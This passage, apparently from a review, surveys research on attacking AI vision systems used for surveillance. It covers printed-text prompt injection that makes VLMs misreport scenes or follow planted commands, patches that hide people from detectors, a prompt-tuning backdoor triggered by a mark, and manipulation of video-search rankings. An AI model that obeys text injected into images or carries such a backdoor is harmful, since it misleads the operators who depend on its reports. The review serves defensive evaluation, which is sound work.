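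The researchers tested GPT-4o and three open models, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. The questions came from three collections and covered object recognition, colours and other attributes, counting, common-sense judgements, driving and general topics. Without added text, GPT-4o answered wrongly in 15.8% of cases, averaged over six test sets. With the text, its error rate rose to 33.8%. The open models' error rate rose from 26.0% to 56.6%. The increase matters more than the final rate, because the final rate includes errors the models would have made anyway.

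GPT-4o's results differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | GPT-4o errors without added text | With added text |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| Naming an attribute | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| Counting | 2.4% | 15.3% |
| Common-sense judgement | 6.6% | 39.0% |
| Questions about driving | 47.1% | 73.4% |
| General questions | 35.6% | 52.4% |

*From Cao and colleagues.*

GPT-4o still recognised nearly all the objects, but its judgements about a scene changed far more often. For a surveillance operator, the question "Is there a person?" is therefore easier to protect from attack than "Is this person behaving suspiciously?" The sets use different pictures and answer formats, so the type of question may not explain the whole difference.

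Knowing the question helped the attacker considerably. In a separate test on LLaVA with 100 image-question pairs, text that fitted both the question and the scene worked best, and text that fitted neither worked worst. On open-ended questions, the full method raised the average error rate by about 15 percentage points, while pasting wrong answers into the image without the planning step raised it by less than one point.

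For the physical test, Cao and colleagues printed the text, put it into real scenes and took new photographs. They present four cases with the models' responses, which show that the effect can survive printing and photography. They give no success rate, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### An unknown question and a real camera

A passer-by normally does not know what an operator will ask, so Ling and colleagues designed an attack that does not depend on the question. Their attacker knows the system's public name but cannot access its weights or prompts or send it test images. He prepares the text with other models and can place an ordinary printed object in the scene.

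The researchers first tested ten models in simulated streets and interiors: three versions each of GPT-4 and Gemini 1, two of Claude 3.5 and two of Llama 3.2. All have newer successors. Across more than 100 user queries, the models answered questions, planned tasks and gave navigation instructions. In 47 of the 60 combinations of model, task and simulator, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, with success rates of 16% to 35%. Ling and colleagues suggest that it was worse at reading text in images. If so, a later version that reads text better could be more vulnerable.

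They then printed the text and filmed it with a camera on a small ground vehicle, in an office, elsewhere inside a building and on an outdoor road. The overall success rate for navigation was between 80% and 98% for the six models tested. When the researchers varied one condition at a time, the rates changed as follows:

| Condition | Range across six models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 61–100% | 91% |
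| Night | 55–97% | 86% |
| Strong blur from uneven ground | 25–55% | 41% |
| Text 1 metre away | 81–99% | 93% |
| Text 3 metres away | 50–89% | 77% |
| Text 5 metres away | 5–36% | 23% |
| Text seen from the front | 67–99% | 92% |
| Text seen at 45° | 53–82% | 71% |
| Text seen at 60° | 3–31% | 15% |

*Physical tests by Ling and colleagues. The averages are calculated from their results for each model.*

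In Ling and colleagues' results, the attack is robust to viewing angles up to 20° but not at 60°, although they describe it as highly robust to viewing angle. At 60°, the same six models followed the text 47% of the time in simulation, about three times as often as with the real camera. Simulated results at steep angles may therefore greatly overstate the physical risk.

The high success rates are also hard to interpret because Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained a target word from the injected text. Under this rule, a model that wrote "there is a sign telling me to stop" would count as successfully attacked, even if it went on to do its task. For a camera system, that sentence would be an accurate caption and a useful warning. The researchers also don't report how often the target word appeared without the injected text.

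The language of the text affected how often some models followed it. GPT-4-turbo followed English text in 98% of cases but French, Spanish and Chinese text in 19% to 24%. GPT-4o followed text in those three languages 87% to 88% of the time, so a site cannot assume that a non-English sign is harmless.

*Devil in the Lens* takes a middle position on what the attacker knows. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which concerns cameras worn on the body, assumes that he knows the type of scene *s* but not the user's exact question *q*. For altered image *x′*, his expected success is the average over the questions people are likely to ask there:

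$$\text{expected success}=\sum_q P(q\mid s)\,A\big(f(q,x')\big)$$

*f* is the model's answer, and *A* is 1 if that answer meets the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise. The wearer of a camera may ask almost anything, so the injected text has to work for many questions, but a surveillance system may ask the same question about every clip. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025), an accuracy test without injected text, used prompts that asked for a short description or a choice from 14 classes, including "Burglary", "Fighting" and "Normal". With such a fixed task, an attacker could guess the question's purpose without seeing its wording.

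### How legible the text has to be

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Cisco researchers Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured the effect of legibility under more controlled conditions. They took 1,000 harmful requests from a publicly available safety benchmark and rendered them, one per image, as black text on a plain white background of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They then asked four VLMs to follow the text and counted how often the models complied. They had turned off the providers' additional safety filters for the three commercial models.

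| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 6-pixel font | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 10-pixel font | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, most effective font size | 7.7% | 21.6% | 75.5% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

*Share of harmful requests with which each model complied, from Balakrishnan and colleagues.*

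Very small text had almost no effect on GPT-4o and Claude, but Qwen still complied with about a quarter of the requests. For all four models, compliance rose steeply up to a font size of about 10 pixels, but larger text made little difference once a model could read it.

The researchers then degraded images containing text in a 20-pixel font. Heavy blur, or a combination of blur, noise and low contrast, cut the success rate by 34% to 96% in relative terms. The largest reduction was Claude's, from 18.0% to 0.7% under heavy blur, and the smallest was Qwen's, from 43.4% to 28.7% under the combined damage. Moderate blur lowered Mistral's rate only from 74.5% to 73.5%. Rotating the text by 30° roughly halved Mistral's rate but left GPT-4o's unchanged. Poor image quality is therefore an unreliable defence, and its effect depends on which model the vendor has chosen.

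Balakrishnan and colleagues also measured the distance between the embedding of each image and the embedding of the same request as typed text. When they averaged the results by font size, smaller distances correlated with higher success rates, with correlations of −0.71 to −0.93. This is consistent with the idea that an injected instruction works when the encoder represents an image of a sentence much as it represents the sentence itself. However, each correlation is based on only 12 font sizes, and more legible text could both reduce the distance and raise the success rate without one causing the other.

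The study measured whether models gave harmful help, not whether they misreported a scene. A refusal can mean that the model could not read the text, or that it read the text and recognised a harmful request. GPT-4o's peak of 8% therefore does not mean that it would ignore 92% of signs. In Ling and colleagues' simulations, where the instructions were not obviously harmful, GPT-4o produced the attacker's word in 88% to 98% of cases. A request to leave a person out of a description may seem just as harmless, so safety training may not lead a model to refuse it.

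The general finding that text has little effect until the model can read it carries over better than the exact threshold, which was measured with clean lettering on a white background. In a blog post on the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues caution that other fonts, colours and surroundings could change the results. They also explain that a judging model counted any answer with useful harmful detail as a success, even if it included a warning.

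### Cars, drones and robots

In the driving study, Chung and colleagues made a rare comparison between false answers alone and false answers combined with instruction-like wording. They digitally inserted text into traffic images and tested four open models, Qwen-VL, Imp, VILA and LLaVA. After the attack, the models' answers matched their original answers only 17% to 35% of the time on counting questions, and 32% to 52% of the time on a set of longer driving questions.

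Adding the instruction-like wording to a single false answer changed the match rate for counting by no more than two percentage points. With several false answers combined, the wording slightly weakened the counting attack but strengthened the attack on questions about particular objects. The false answer itself seems to have caused most of the effect in these older models. The added wording was mild, so a direct command might have a stronger effect.

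*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) later targeted commands more directly, in robotic systems where a VLM's written output guides a vehicle. The attacker has no access to the weights but knows the task and the system prompt and can test texts on the model beforehand, which is much more knowledge than Ling and colleagues allow. The highest success rates were 95.5% for tracking objects from the air, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for choosing a drone's emergency landing site. With a real robotic vehicle, the rate reached at least 87%.

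The aerial tracking system is the closest of these to surveillance, because it searches drone images for an object that matches a written description. But the published rate comes from simulation, with an attacker who has optimised both the text and its appearance. In one example with a driving system based on GPT-4o, two plain signs failed and the model correctly stopped for pedestrians, but one of the signs worked after the researchers changed only its colours. Finding that a few improvised signs have no effect therefore reveals little about what a prepared attacker could do.

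A sign can also cause harm without changing the final answer. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, looked for text that makes a model write long chains of reasoning before it decides. Their printed sign slowed Kimi-VL by a factor of 4.7, Qwen3-VL by 2.1 and Gemma 3 by 2. In a separate digital test, long random text barely changed the response time (0.97 to 1.04 times normal), so the delay came from the content of the text and not just its length.

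In one example, the optimised text led to a 714-token answer that took 47.7 seconds, compared with 115 tokens and 8.2 seconds for random text. If a VLM reviews alerts one after another, such delays could also hold up alerts from other cameras. Han and colleagues did not test this. They filmed one static office scene, with the camera 14 centimetres above the floor and the sign less than two metres away.

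### Fixed cameras and video

No published study appears to have tested printed instructions with a fixed overhead camera and a complete surveillance pipeline. Ling and colleagues name video surveillance as a use of these models, but their camera moved towards the text on a vehicle, so the letters appeared larger as it approached. A wall-mounted camera does not move, although a person carrying text can walk towards it.

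Text in the scene can appear very small from a surveillance camera's viewpoint. For example, if a camera has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 90°, its image is 20 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, which gives 96 pixels per metre. A letter 3 centimetres tall is then about 3 pixels high, and an A3 sheet facing the camera fills about 0.06% of the frame. In Ling and colleagues' simulations, success had already fallen to between 0% and 38% when the object carrying the text filled 3% of the image. Upright text also appears at a steep angle when the person carrying it is close to a camera mounted high on a wall.

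These conditions protect wide views better than narrow ones. Cameras at doors, counters and vehicle barriers often film people from a few metres away. Software may also crop the image to a person or vehicle before passing it to the VLM. Cropping cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded, but it can preserve letters that would become unreadable if the software shrank the full frame.

Some evidence exists for video in general. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) digitally overlaid a wrong answer on the frames of existing videos and asked models multiple-choice questions about them. Across three benchmarks, the overlay consistently and substantially lowered the accuracy of the six models tested, which ranged from the small Qwen3-VL-8B to InternVL3.5-241B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even recent, large models that saw several frames were therefore susceptible to the error. However, the text was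 a false answer, not a command on an object moving through the scene.

Written instructions can also take effect through stored captions, and a single-image test would miss this. A VLM might correctly transcribe a sign into its caption without following it. If a language model later summarizes many captions, it receives the instruction as ordinary text, unaffected by blur or viewing angle. *When Prompts Control Robots* simulated a similar step by adding the attacker's text directly to the list of things a robot had observed. Nobody seems to have tried this with surveillance captions, where one sign could affect a summary that covers other clips or cameras.

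## Experiments with patches on detectors that take a text query

An adversarial patch is a pattern of colours and shapes that a computer adjusts step by step until a model stops finding the object that carries it. The pattern does not need to contain readable words. In video analytics, these patches usually target the detector, because the system cannot track a person the detector misses.

Researchers have used printed patches against closed-set person detectors since at least 2019. For detectors that take a text query, most of the evidence comes from one study, in which Liang and colleagues compared eleven models.

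### What a patch suppresses

To compute a patch, the attacker picks a value inside the model that must be high for the model to report a person, then changes the pattern to lower it. In a closed-set detector, this value is the confidence for the class "person". The detector computes this confidence for many candidate regions and reports a person if it is high in any of them, so the patch has to lower the highest confidence.

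In an open-vocabulary detector, the patch has to reduce the similarity between the region and the query, so its effect may depend on the query. A patch computed against "person" probably also weakens the match with "pedestrian", which has a similar embedding. The match with a longer query such as "man carrying a ladder" also depends on the ladder, which the patch leaves visible. Liang and colleagues computed their patches for these detectors against the single word "person", so they did not measure whether the effect varies with the query.

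In a VLM, the patch lowers the probability of the tokens with which the model would begin a box around the person.

The finished patches for detectors contain fine, busy patterns, while those for VLMs contain shapes that resemble lettering. This may reflect how much VLMs learn from text in images. Broad, letter-like shapes might also survive distance and compression better than fine patterns, but the study did not test either idea.

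### One test for eleven models

Liang and colleagues compared three closed-set detectors (YOLO11s, YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2), three open-vocabulary detectors (YOLO-World and two sizes of Grounding DINO) and five VLMs. The VLMs have at most 4 billion parameters, small enough to be candidates for running on a camera or a small computer beside it. The researchers computed a separate patch for each model using 1,324 photographs and tested it on 331 others. Each photograph shows exactly one person, and the model has to draw a box around them.

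The results are conditional attack success rates, which exclude photographs in which even a plain grey square makes the model fail. For example, if a detector finds the person in 90 of 100 photographs with the grey square but misses the person in 18 of those 90 with the patch, the conditional rate is 20%.

If the other 10 photographs also fail with the patch, subtracting them from the 28 failures gives 18%. This is slightly too low because it still divides by all 100 photographs, including the 10 that already failed without the patch.

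The grey square control matters most for models that draw tight boxes. When something covers part of the body, such a model may draw a smaller box that no longer overlaps the true box enough to count as a detection. Without the control, the most precise models could appear the most vulnerable to the patch.

Liang and colleagues also sorted the failures into three kinds: omissions, where the model draws no valid box; substitutions, where it draws a box on the patch; and displacements, where it draws a box that is on neither the person nor the patch.

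| Model | Type | All failures | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Closed-set | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| YOLO26s | Closed-set | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Closed-set | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Grounding DINO, tiny | Open-vocabulary | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Grounding DINO, base | Open-vocabulary | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
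| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

*Conditional attack success rates from Liang and colleagues. Small differences in the sums come from rounding.*

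Accepting free text does not by itself make a detector more or less vulnerable to patches. Grounding DINO fails about as often as the closed-set RT-DETRv2, while YOLO-World fails less than a third as often. The VLMs' failure rates range from 9% to 58%. A buyer who knows only that a product uses "a vision-language model" therefore knows little about its resistance to patches and needs results for the particular model.

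With roughly 300 photographs per model, chance can shift a rate near 50% by five or six points, so the differences among Grounding DINO's base version, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3 are too small to matter. The researchers also computed only one patch per model, and a second attempt might have produced a stronger or weaker one. The VLMs received smaller images than the detectors (448 by 448 pixels against 640 by 640), which makes the two groups harder to compare.

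The study does not explain why YOLO-World did so much better than Grounding DINO. Neither YOLO-World's image encoder nor its size explains the difference. The encoder comes from the YOLO series, whose closed-set members were the two most vulnerable models in the test. The tested YOLO-World has 76 million parameters, far more than YOLO11s with 9.5 million, but both versions of Grounding DINO are larger.

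An earlier experiment also found no special weakness in a text-query detector. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, attacked seven detectors with faint changes to the whole image instead of a patch. When they computed the changes using each detector's own weights, GLIP, which takes text queries, lost 15% of its average precision. One closed-set detector lost 8%, and the other five lost between 17% and 43%. However, the attack ran for only ten steps and used a method designed for targets whose weights the attacker does not have, so a stronger white-box attack might have changed the order.

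### How much depends on the confidence threshold

Liang and colleagues used common confidence thresholds, 0.5 for the closed-set detectors and 0.3 for the open-vocabulary ones, and then repeated the test with other thresholds.

| Detector | Threshold of 0.1 | Usual threshold | Highest threshold tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% | 65.3% | 67.9% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 61.9% | 68.6% |
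| Grounding DINO, tiny | 4.5% | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| Grounding DINO, base | 3.6% | 54.9% | 77.4% |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 18.2% | 23.1% |

*Conditional attack success rates at different thresholds, from Liang and colleagues. The highest threshold was 0.7 for closed-set and 0.4 for open-vocabulary detectors.*

Grounding DINO's failure rate falls from more than half to about 4% when the threshold drops from 0.3 to 0.1. The detector still put a box on the person in nearly all the photographs, but the patch had often lowered the box's score to between 0.1 and 0.3, so the software discarded it at the higher threshold. YOLO11s, by contrast, still misses two thirds of the people at 0.1.

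The headline figures for Grounding DINO therefore depend partly on its configuration, which an integrator can change. But a lower threshold also lets through boxes on coats, shadows and signs. The experiment cannot show how many, because every photograph contains a person and a model passes if any of its boxes lands on that person. Extra boxes do not lower a model's score in this test, and some could match the person by chance. At a real site they would cause false alarms, so the operator would have to count those on ordinary footage before choosing a threshold.

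The table also rules out a simple ranking of the two detector types. Grounding DINO looks about as weak as RT-DETRv2 at the usual thresholds, but far stronger at a threshold of 0.1. Scores from different detectors do not have the same meaning, so using the same threshold for all of them would not make the comparison fairer.

### Missing boxes and misplaced boxes

A model's output format largely predicts which kind of failure the patch causes. In a closed-set detector, lowering a detection's confidence removes its box. Omissions make up 93% to 95% of failures in the two closed-set YOLO models.

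At least 97% of the failures of the VLMs InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 are also omissions. Both models output a special token to open a box before giving its coordinates. If the patch makes this token unlikely enough, they output no box.

The other three VLMs write coordinates as ordinary text. No single token determines whether they output a box, and they tend to write coordinates whether or not the person is visible. The patch can move the box but rarely removes it. Qwen3-VL and LFM2.5-VL never failed by leaving out the box in this test.

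Grounding DINO falls between these patterns. It filters boxes by score, which leads to omissions, but a box around the patch or another part of the picture can still match the word "person" well enough to be kept. In the base version, nearly half of the failures were misplaced boxes.

The VLMs that write coordinates as plain text were also the least affected of the five, but this may be partly because Liang and colleagues tried only to suppress the box. A patch designed to push the coordinates away from the person might succeed more often against these models, and one designed to produce an empty answer might cause omissions.

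Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one. A program that should receive a box for a person can flag an error when none arrives. A misplaced box gives no such warning, and a VLM attaches no confidence score that might reveal the mistake. If the box lands on the patch, it is only about as large as the patch, so software that estimates distance from box size will place the person too far away.

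This ranking does not always hold for security cameras. Software can detect that a box is missing only if something indicates there should be one, and many cameras show an empty gate or corridor most of the time. A track that stops in the middle of the picture might provide that indication, but a person the detector misses from the moment they enter leaves no track. A misplaced box still records that a person was present, and it may trigger an alarm.

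A displaced box can cause harm later in the pipeline. A line-crossing rule may use the wrong position, and a search index may store the embedding of a piece of wall instead of the man in the red jacket. The tracking software may also continue his track with the false boxes, which would hide the gap that would have revealed the error. In a crowd, a displaced box could land on a bystander, but Liang and colleagues could not observe this because they used only single-person photographs.

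Every photograph contained a person, so the study also does not show how often the models draw a box when nobody is there. A VLM that always outputs coordinates would do well in this test, but it could not serve as an alarm unless another step first checked whether anyone was present.

### New scenes and reworded queries

Liang and colleagues next used the same patches on 999 daytime street images from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The images come from cameras on moving vehicles, and the researchers had not used any of them to compute the patches. Even without a patch, all the models found fewer people in these images. MiniCPM-V found 51% of the people and InternVL3 only 28%.

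On a different set of pictures, the patches became more effective against some models and less effective against others. Their success rate rose from 78% to 86% for YOLO11s, from 20% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 18% to 25% for YOLO-World, but fell from 65% to 39% for YOLO26s and from 55% to 15% for PaliGemma 2. Results from one set of pictures therefore poorly predict results on another, even with the same model and patch.

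The kind of failure changed more consistently. For Grounding DINO's tiny version, the overall rate hardly moved (64% to 62%), but omissions fell from 49% to 9% and misplaced boxes replaced them. In the base version, omissions fell from 30% to 1%. InternVL3's omissions fell from 57% to 5%, while its misplaced boxes rose from 1% to 30%. The closed-set detectors and YOLO-World still failed mainly by omission. An integrator who has seen a model fail by omission in the laboratory therefore cannot assume that it will fail the same way on site.

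InternVL3's figures need particular caution. The model found about 276 people in the unaltered Waymo images but 305 with the grey square added, which suggests its boxes on these images are unstable to begin with. The conditional rate also covers only those 305 images, fewer than a third of the total.

The wording of the request also matters. For each VLM, Liang and colleagues kept the same patch and tried three other ways of asking for the person. The figure for MiniCPM-V, the most robust model under the original wording, rose from 9.2% to 19.7%, 30.1% and 42.7%. LFM2.5-VL's fell from 14.3% to between 1.3% and 2.3%, and Qwen3-VL's stayed between 17% and 20%.

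The patch succeeded in 57% of cases when PaliGemma 2 had to detect "all pedestrians", but in only 39% when the query was "all persons". The 39% rate is lower than MiniCPM-V's worst result, so the choice of wording can reverse the order of the most and least robust VLMs in the main table.

An attack would normally work best with the wording used to compute it, as it did for LFM2.5-VL, so MiniCPM-V's result is surprising. Perhaps the other wordings made its boxes less accurate, so a smaller disturbance could push them off the person, but the study does not investigate the cause. Developers who write a fixed request into their product can test several wordings and keep one that resists the attack. This would help least against an attacker who knows the wording and can compute a new patch for it.

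The researchers did not reword the queries for the open-vocabulary detectors. In a surveillance product, these are the queries that operators write themselves and change most often.

### From single photographs to a camera system

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) reviews what such experiments leave out. It classifies attacks by whether the system analyzes single frames or tracks people over time, which sensors it uses, what object carries the pattern, and what error the attacker wants. The error may be a missed person, a false detection, or a track that switches from one person to another.

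They also arrange the possible tests in five stages:

1. Digital tests on single frames
2. Printed or worn patterns at short range in a laboratory
3. Different distances, cameras and image processing
4. Success across many frames, including effects on tracking
5. Systems that combine visible light with thermal cameras, and patterns that the wearer can switch on

According to Dela Cruz and colleagues, most studies cover only the early stages. The comparison of eleven models, which used digital white-box patches, belongs to the first stage. Liang and colleagues tested each patch only on the model it was made for, so the results do not show what an attacker could do against a product whose detector they do not know.

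The largest gap in the evidence is probably how well patches work over time. Suppose a patch hides a person in 55% of frames, and the software checks eight frames as he walks past. If the outcome in each frame were independent, he would escape detection in all eight less than 1% of the time. If conditions stayed the same throughout the clip, so that the patch worked in every frame or in none, he would escape 55% of the time. The true figure probably lies between these extremes, but tests on single photographs cannot determine it.

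A test that counts only missed boxes can also underrate an attack. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that an attack that rarely hides anyone can still damage a record if it causes the tracker to confuse two people. The type of sensor matters too, because a pattern visible only in ordinary light may have no effect on a thermal camera.

No published study appears to have printed a patch made for an open-vocabulary detector and tested it with a camera. The closest evidence comes from *BadPatch* (2024), which tested nine printed shirts designed to fool an older detector. Researchers took 1,131 photographs with 20 participants in places such as a campus, a subway station and a shopping mall. The shirts helped their wearers evade YOLOv5s, a closed-set detector.

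Liang and colleagues included 41 of these photographs in their test set. Before the researchers added a new patch, YOLO-World, both versions of Grounding DINO and the newer closed-set detectors each found all 41 people. The printed patterns therefore seem not to work against these models, although with so few photographs, a failure rate of up to about 7% is still plausible.

A patch made for the model under attack can still be effective. With new patches digitally added to the same 41 photographs, YOLO11s and YOLO26s failed in every case that passed the grey-square control. The tiny version of Grounding DINO failed in 85% of cases and the base version in 59%, but YOLO-World failed in only 2.5%.

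Printing usually weakens a patch. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tested closed-set detectors on photographs of ten printed patches, taken at 15 locations. The patches were less effective in print than digitally, though those that did well digitally also tended to do well in print. If this holds for open-vocabulary detectors, the digital rates overstate how well patches would work in print, but their ranking of models may still be useful.

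Models that take text can respond to printed patterns. In *TRAP* (2026), a printed patch made a robot-control model that takes images and text carry out the attacker's task in 5 of 15 trials. But that model plans movements and does not search for people.

Future tests with printed patches will also need to define success sensibly. *DisPatch* (2025), which is mainly about removing patches, includes such a test on two closed-set detectors with 600 video frames. The person counts as hidden unless the detector draws a correct box with a confidence above 0.9. A correct detection at 0.85 would therefore count as a success for the patch, although a product with a threshold of 0.5 would have raised the alarm. Grounding DINO's results change steeply between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, which shows how much this choice can matter.

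### A detector that someone has tampered with

The patches described so far exploit weaknesses that a model already has. An attacker can also add a weakness while adapting the model for a customer. Raj and Arora (2026) studied this supply-chain attack on Grounding DINO and GLIP in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*.

In the study's scenario, a company has a few hundred labelled pictures and hires an outside party to make a public detector work better on them. Prompt tuning is a way to adapt a model that needs few resources. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers that the model processes along with the image and the query. The study trained 0.2 million of these values, compared with 21 to 36 million for ordinary retraining of parts of the model.

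The outside party trains these numbers to make the detector find everything the customer asks for in ordinary pictures but miss any object that carries a particular mark. This hidden behaviour, which only the chosen mark sets off, is called a backdoor.

Raj and Arora tested it on six small collections of pictures and measured average precision for one class in each:

| Class the attacker wants to hide | Original model, no mark | Tampered model, no mark | Tampered model, with mark |
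|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 78.5 | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| Jellyfish | 27.5 | 51.4 | 3.6 |
| Cars in drone images | 25.1 | 39.8 | 35.2 |
| Lobsters | 36.1 | 58.4 | 6.9 |
| People in thermal images | 42.7 | 63.9 | 24.6 |
| Mushrooms | 51.0 | 80.4 | 26.3 |

*Average precision for Grounding DINO, averaged over three training runs, from Raj and Arora.*

On unmarked pictures, the tampered model does better than the original in every row. A customer who tested it on ordinary pictures would see the improvement he had paid for and no sign of the backdoor.

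Raj and Arora count the attack as successful if the mark at least halves the average precision and the tampered model still beats the original on unmarked images. The attack met this standard on five of the six datasets, but the mark made little difference on the sixth, which shows cars seen from a drone. The result for people in thermal images is the most relevant to security cameras, but that dataset has only 142 training and 41 test images. When the attack targeted GLIP, average precision for people in the thermal dataset fell from 63.5 to 3.0.

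The study also shows how a success rate can mislead. Raj and Arora compared their method with a simpler one that tampers only with the text side of the model. On the thermal images, the simpler method had a success rate of 100%, yet average precision was 55.3 without the mark and 55.8 with it. The success rate is the share of marked objects for which the detector gives no good box with a confidence above 0.5. Raj and Arora explain that a model can reach 100% by suppressing detections of the object's class whether or not the mark is present.

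By their standard, tampering with only the text side failed on all six datasets with Grounding DINO but succeeded on four of the six with GLIP, which takes in the learned text values at a later point. An auditor therefore cannot treat an adaptation as safe just because it leaves the image encoder unchanged.

The same method can change labels instead of hiding objects. In the vehicle pictures, the tampered Grounding DINO labelled 79% of the marked objects from other classes as buses. The rate fell to 71% when the query was "buses" instead of "bus", to 49% with "omnibus", and to 4% with "a bus". Raj and Arora suspect that the backdoor had become tied to the exact word, and that an attacker could fix this by training with several versions of the query.

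The marks were added digitally, so it is unclear how well a printed mark would work in front of a camera. The attacker must also control the detector's adaptation, which a passer-by does not. But once the backdoor is in place, anyone who knows the mark can use it without further access to the model or the video stream. To reduce the risk, a buyer can ask who adapted the detector and with what data, or have the work done in-house from the public weights. Comparing detectors by their resistance to ordinary patches would not reveal a backdoor, because the original model does not contain it.

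## Experiments on video search and event description

A detector either finds a person or misses them, but video search returns a ranked list, so it can fail to show an operator a relevant clip without misclassifying anything. An operator who looks at only the first ten results won't see the clip ranked eleventh, even if it matches the query better than almost everything else in the archive. Written descriptions also leave out most of what happens in a clip.

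### How a small drop in score can lose a clip

In an invented example, twelve cameras record about a million ten-second clips in ten days. An operator searches for "man carrying a ladder", and only one clip shows this. The similarity scores of the other clips follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.02. If there are *N* other clips and the right one has a score of *s*, its expected rank is

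$$\text{expected rank}=1+N\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{s-0.18}{0.02}\right)\right]$$

Here Φ gives the share of the other clips that score below *s*.

| Score of the right clip | Rank among 1,000 clips | Rank among 1,000,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.26 | 1 | 33 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 234 |
| 0.24 | 2 | 1,351 |

If the clip's score drops from 0.28 to 0.24, it moves from the top of the list to page 136, at ten results per page, although it still scores higher than 99.9% of the archive. If the operator knows the camera and a four-hour period, the search covers only 1,440 clips, and the clip ranks about third.

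In real footage, a camera films the same gate thousands of times, so many clips may have almost the same score. An even smaller drop in score could then push the correct clip below hundreds of others.

The experiments below rank 1,000 videos at a time, so they probably understate how far a clip can fall in a large archive. They may also overstate how easily an attacker can push an unrelated clip to the top. In the example, the best of 1,000 unrelated clips typically scores about 0.24, but the best of a million scores about 0.28.

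### Attacks on the ranking

In *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who tries to move his video higher in search results by making faint changes to its frames before uploading it to a public platform. They attacked three search models (Singularity, DRL and Cap4Video) using 1,000 videos from each of three collections of YouTube and Flickr clips.

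For each video, they searched with its own caption and took the captions of the top 20 results as target queries. They used half of these to compute the attack and the other half to test it, so the attacker knew roughly what people would search for but not their exact words.

The experiments covered three levels of access. In the white-box test, the attacker had access to the whole model. In the "grey-box" test, the attacker had the image and text encoders but not the module that compares their outputs. In the black-box test, the attacker computed the attack on one of the other two models and knew only the video's category, which also served as the query.

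| Attacker's access | Singularity | DRL | Cap4Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 22.9% → 73.7% | 15.8% → 84.6% | 13.4% → 88.9% |
| Grey-box | 22.9% → 28.3% | 15.8% → 78.4% | 13.4% → 10.5% |
| Black-box, better surrogate | 9.8% → 16.1% | 6.3% → 46.3% | 3.0% → 45.3% |

*Share of test queries for which the video ranked among the first five, before and after the attack, on the MSR-VTT collection, from Tian and colleagues. The black-box figures start lower because the queries were category names.*

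Access to the encoders alone was nearly enough to attack DRL but not Cap4Video, which has an extra module that combines the frames. In the black-box test, DRL and Cap4Video, which use the same type of image encoder, were good surrogates for each other. Singularity uses a different type, and attacks computed on it raised the top-five share only from 6.3% to 8.5% on DRL and from 3.0% to 3.3% on Cap4Video.

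The failed attacks are more informative about evasion. Tian and colleagues also adapted an older image-search method to promote videos, but in the grey-box test on Singularity it lowered the top-five share from 22.9% to 4.1%. They explain that hiding a video is easier than promoting it, because promotion has to move the embedding into a small region close to several queries, while suppression can move it in almost any direction away from them. However, the test queries were captions of similar videos, so the result does not show whether the altered video would also disappear from a search for what it contains.

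Tian and colleagues cite an earlier suppression attack by Yang and colleagues but could not include it in their comparison because no reproducible code was available. Both studies count how often a video reaches or leaves the top of the list. A top-five share does not show whether a clip has fallen to tenth place or to thousandth, which matters to a searcher who is willing to scroll.

Promoting decoys can also hide a real match. If a search shows only five results, five decoys with higher scores push the match out of the results, and a VLM that rejects the decoys cannot recover it unless it also received lower-ranked candidates.

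Text-based person search finds pictures of a specific pedestrian from a written description. *Person Text-Image Matching via Text-Feature Interpretability Embedding and External Attack Node Implantation* (2022) simulates disturbances inside the network during training to make this matching more robust, but this is a training method, not a test against an attacker.

*Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021), an older experiment, attacked a related task in which the system takes a picture of a person and looks for the same person on other cameras. Digital changes to the pictures cut one model's mean average precision, which here measures how close to the top of the list the correct pictures appear, by about 77%. The result shows that attacks can severely disrupt rankings of people, but it is weak evidence about text queries or current encoders.

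### Removing one object from a description

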